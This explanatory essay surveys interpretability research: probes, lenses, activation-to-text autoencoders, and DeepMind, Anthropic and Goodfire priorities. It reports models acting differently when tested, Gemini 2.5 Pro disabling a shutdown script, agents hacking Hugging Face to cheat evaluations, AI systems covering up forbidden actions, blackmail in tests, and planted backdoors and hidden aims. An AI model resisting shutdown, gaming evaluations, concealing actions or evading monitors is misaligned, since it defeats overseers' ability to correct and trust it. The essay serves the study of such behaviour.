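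*Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on this full time, and lists Lucius Bushnaq and Leo Gao among them. Gao trains weight-sparse models whose circuits a person can trace, then tries to link those models to ordinary ones. Goodfire studies ordinary models directly. Cammarata calls this "rapid normal science". Researchers look at neurons and circuits, watch data flow through them, and have AI agents run very large numbers of experiments to test explanations. He contrasts this with listing the features one expects to find and designing ever more sophisticated ways to extract them.

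The best results so far are the retrained image classifier that Cammarata feels he mostly understands and, in language models, circuits like the one for counting brackets, which let Gao's team predict a mistake. Both are a long way from a complete account of a leading model. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explained why Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims for one. They listed several obstacles:

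- Networks may store features in superposition across several layers at once.
- Models now write at length, choose words partly at random and use tools, so there is a much more complicated process to explain.
- Descriptions based on sparse autoencoders contain errors that show no sign of going away.
- Networks can repair themselves when an experimenter switches something off, which hides what the missing component did.
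- Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the most capable ones.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, previously reverse engineered the network that learned clock arithmetic. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of this research "probably dead". *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes a passage in which Nanda says he sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

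About eleven months later, Goodfire published evidence that most neurons have one main job. If that holds up, superposition is a smaller obstacle than it looked, at least inside the MLP layers. But networks would still repair themselves, and readable neurons wouldn't explain how thousands of randomly chosen words led an agent to a decision. The DeepMind team still regards complete reverse engineering as one bet among several, and wants to judge it by what people can do with the results.

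### Solving one problem at a time

The DeepMind team applied this standard to its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations with few features. The errors became smaller, but nobody could say how small they had to be or what smaller errors would make possible. The team learned far more from practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests.

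The researchers now start with what they call a North Star, a goal that would bring people closer to handling advanced AI safely, such as stopping models from acting differently when someone tests them. They then choose a proxy task, which is a test on a current model that should show whether a method advances the goal. They try simple methods first, including plain prompting, and develop new ones only when those fail. When they explore without a task in mind, they try to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working.

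Their main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey then used a steering vector, which is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. A simple way to make one is to compare two prompts:

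v = (activations on a prompt that suggests a test) − (activations on a prompt that doesn't)

When researchers subtracted a vector of this kind while Sonnet was running, they partly suppressed its awareness of being tested, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite all the work that had gone into them.

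The 8% figure is only a rough guide. The suppression was partial, so the rate could be higher with no awareness at all. But subtracting a vector can also disturb a model in other ways, which might have caused some of the misbehaviour. The choice of vector also matters, because many vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without making it commit blackmail in them. Nanda, Engels and colleagues warn against selecting vectors for the misbehaviour they produce. That would repeat the mistake of rewarding a search for large effects, which can find structure that a model doesn't use. Researchers should choose a vector for how well it suppresses awareness, and only then measure the misbehaviour.

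Sometimes the simplest method is to read a model's written reasoning and change the prompt, without examining its internals. The DeepMind team did this to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. They found that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. This settled the matter with little effort, but it relied on written reasoning, which is becoming a less reliable guide.

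Success on a proxy task can also be misleading. The team imagines a lie detector that works only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made up of such statements but fail on a model that deceived people strategically.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to the whole pragmatic approach. Methods that use a model's internals require more resources than methods that only look at its behaviour, but under this approach researchers judge both by the same score. Work then survives if it scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also worried about seeking results within about ten years. Such a rule might have discouraged Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress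 comes from modest improvements, which could substantially reduce the risks from AI.

The complaint about scores is only partly fair, because a proxy task can test understanding. If researchers think that one direction in a model's activations makes it refuse harmful requests, they can delete that direction and check whether the model then complies, as they would predict. Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and had other researchers try to discover it. The point about Newton is harder to answer, because nobody can count the discoveries that a research programme prevented.

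### Reading what a model represents

Someone who is monitoring a model wants to know what it represents now, and can often do without knowing how its weights produced that state. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, the weighted sum of activations that beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Suppose a probe for cheating has weights of 0.5, 1 and −1 on three activations, and a bias b of −2. If the activations are 4, 3 and 1, the score is 2 + 3 − 1 − 2 = 2. If the probe flags any score above zero, it flags this one. This calculation takes so little computing that a developer can run a probe on every token.

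Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and that probes can use it to detect reward hacking in real time. Its example of the problem is a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to work out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. The title claims that models know they are reward hacking, which a probe alone can't show. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes detect correlations, not causes, and need carefully chosen data. If most of the cheating in the examples happened on difficult tasks, for instance, a probe might be detecting difficulty.

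Unlike a probe, the J-lens (short for Jacobian lens) doesn't need labelled examples of what it should detect. A Jacobian is a table that lists how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in a body of text, which gives each layer a fixed way to convert its vectors into words. If someone asks a model for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the lens might show "France" at a middle layer, even though the model only writes "Paris".

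However, very noisy tables from some positions can distort the average, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates*. If 99 positions give an entry the value 1 and one position gives −50, the average is 0.49, about half the typical value. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a table for each group and combines the tables using learned weights. In practice, the weighting mostly removes the influence of groups that give poor results. In their tests, the new lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the old one, though they describe the work as preliminary.

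Single words can't express much of what a model represents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to describe activations in ordinary prose:

1. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector and writes a description of it.
2. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads the description and tries to reproduce the vector.
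3. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reproduction is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

If the reconstructor can recover the vector from the text, the text must carry information about the vector. But training includes no check on whether the text is true, so a false detail can survive if it does little harm to the reconstruction. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises this problem, among other complaints, and warns that the verbaliser can invent the thoughts someone is trying to monitor. Nobody can trace which part of a vector led to a particular statement, either.

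Even so, the descriptions recover hidden information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions could reveal a user's gender or occupation when it could be inferred from the conversation. A pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used them to look for cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the measured rate of awareness of being tested was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned it in writing. The measured rate was still 4% on conversations from ordinary use, which were included for comparison.

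With that much noise, low readings mean little. Suppose the tool reports awareness in 6% of cases, never misses a real one, and raises a false alarm in 4% of the rest. If the true rate is p, then

p + 0.04 × (1 − p) = 0.06,

so p is only about 2%, and roughly two thirds of the reports are false. The better evidence is that the measured rate changed as predicted when the researchers steered the model's awareness or edited the tests to change how realistic they were. AI agents with access to the descriptions also did better than other agents at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the problem.

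Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried using a model's own neurons, which need no further training, to detect harmful text and steer the model. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, using the passages that activated each one most, its automated description and the words that the J-lens gave for its output. In open models, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained steering methods.

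Neurons are therefore most useful when nobody has labelled examples yet. Researchers can also use them to see how further training has changed a model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, and this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Some of the models they tested had backdoors, which make a model behave differently when a secret cue appears. However, researchers had planted these behaviours, which may be easier to find than behaviours that nobody intended.

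### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team was once among the main supporters of complete reverse engineering, but this is no longer its main aim. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the old focus was to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates on research that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models reason and generalise, but no longer only at the level of small components.

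One reason is that a complete account has been hard to produce, whereas translating internal activity into text is working better. Lindsey also thinks safety work now needs these tools urgently. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions their instructions forbade. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted, and what in its situation led it to act that way.

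Tools that turn activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models. Lindsey warns that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. False alarms may be part of the reason. A monitor that raised them at the 4% rate seen on ordinary conversations in the Opus 4.6 audit would flag 40,000 of every million harmless conversations, and someone would have to check those by other means.

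Anthropic's new priorities resemble DeepMind's, but the teams work somewhat differently. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when his team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. The main example DeepMind gives of pragmatic research therefore came in large part from curiosity, which gives some support to the reader who brought up Newton. But Lindsey's team also had early access to new models, and there is more to find by chance in a model that few people have examined.

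### Choosing what a model learns

Monitoring finds problems after training has produced them. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data or rewards, and train it again, hoping the problem is gone. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes "intentional design", which uses interpretability during training to see what a model would learn from each example and to decide what it should keep.

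Goodfire illustrates the idea with a text that solves a simple mathematics problem in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts would make a model better at mathematics and also make it talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire measures how much a training update involves each feature of a sparse autoencoder:

involvement of a feature = average over tokens of z × (f · g)

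Here z is the feature's strength on a token, f is its direction, and g is the gradient at that token. The product f · g measures how much f and g agree. If a feature has a strength of 2 on the first token, where f · g is 0.3, and a strength of 0 on the second, the average is (0.6 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.3. In Goodfire's example, the update involved mathematics and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". If asked to make the model "stop talking like a pirate", a developer could then block the changes linked to features with pirate labels.

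Just deleting those directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the text still rewards pirate speech and the model finds another way to represent it. Goodfire uses other algorithms, which it says share the principle of not fighting the training process. In a related project that the DeepMind team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop models from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example. After several failed attempts, they succeeded by deleting the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. This could also prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

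Goodfire says that people often mistake intentional design for an attempt to write networks by hand or build human rules of thumb into them, and that it wants to do neither. In intentional design, training forms the parts, and people identify them and influence how they change, whereas a designer of hand-built modules decides what each part will do before training. Gradient routing, which Goodfire counts among its inspirations, is closer to hand-built modules because the developer chooses in advance which part of the network will learn a subject.

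Goodfire's most advanced reported result is a reduction in hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. The company trained a probe to detect them and used the probe's score as a reward. The model could have learned to evade the probe, so Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. Since training never changes the copy, the model can't improve its score by rearranging its own activations. It could still learn to write falsehoods that the probe misses when run on the copy, but Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training. The probe could also still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

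So far, Goodfire can shape only relatively simple behaviours and small circuits. The meaning of a model's components can also drift during training, which would make their labels outdated. And researchers can't prevent a model from learning something that their tools don't reveal.

Using interpretability in training also makes it less useful as an independent check. Goodfire suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. This would help if the two sets fail in different cases. If both miss the same kind of deception, training could reduce detectable deception and leave the rest, and the model would pass the test.

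### How much understanding does each purpose need?

The choice between these aims depends on what people want to do with the results.

| Purpose | What people need to know | How they can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a known warning sign | Which internal signal accompanies it | Measure errors on new examples |
| Trace the cause of an incident | What made the difference in that case | Change the suspected cause and try again |
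| Predict behaviour in new settings | Which mechanism is at work, and when another would take over | Make predictions before testing |
| Show that no hidden aim exists | Everything that could contain one | No single test is enough |

To recognise a warning sign, people need a detector and a good estimate of its error rate, but they don't need to know how the model computes the signal. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved among the things overseers may have to detect. Probes are well suited to this when labelled examples exist.

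People investigating an incident already know that something happened, so they can concentrate on one case. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian for no apparent reason, and descriptions of its activations helped investigators trace this to badly formatted training data. An explanation like this can be enough to fix the problem even if nearly everything else about the model remains unknown, but the next strange answer may have a different cause.

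Prediction is harder, because an explanation that fits every case so far may leave out a mechanism that hasn't been active yet. In Filan's example, an explanation of how a model behaves before anyone factors RSA-2048 may not predict what it does afterwards. For this reason, testingthewaters would test explanations on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs. But a partial explanation is still useful if people know where it applies, because they can restrict the model to those settings and correct the explanation when a prediction fails.

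Of these purposes, only showing that a model has no hidden aim seems to need nearly complete coverage. Ruling out an aim means checking every place where one could be, while the other three purposes concern a particular signal, incident or range of situations. A model with a hidden aim might also behave well until it had an opportunity to act on it, so investigators would learn little from its ordinary behaviour about where to look.

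A partial search can still make a hidden aim less likely. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and an audit would find it 80% of the time. If the audit finds nothing and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%.

To reduce that chance to 1 in 10,000, auditors could miss only about 1 hidden aim in 1,100. Measuring a miss rate that low would take a very large number of models with known aims. Researchers can plant aims in models for this purpose, as Marks and colleagues did, but real aims might be harder to find than planted ones.

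The DeepMind team disputes that this makes complete understanding the right goal. It treats finding planted aims as a task on which partial methods can improve, and Nanda doubts anyone could achieve the coverage a guarantee would need. His view is compatible with the argument that a guarantee requires nearly complete coverage, but it implies that people should accept less certainty than a guarantee would give and also use other safeguards. Goodfire also thinks developers can make meaningful progress in shaping a model's character without a complete account of its mechanisms.

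A narrower search might be enough if every aim had to pass through the same small part of a network before it could affect the model's behavior. Inspectors could then watch only that part, much as a programmer can use an interface without reading the code behind it. They would first have to show that no aim could take another route, and nobody has shown this for an ordinary network.
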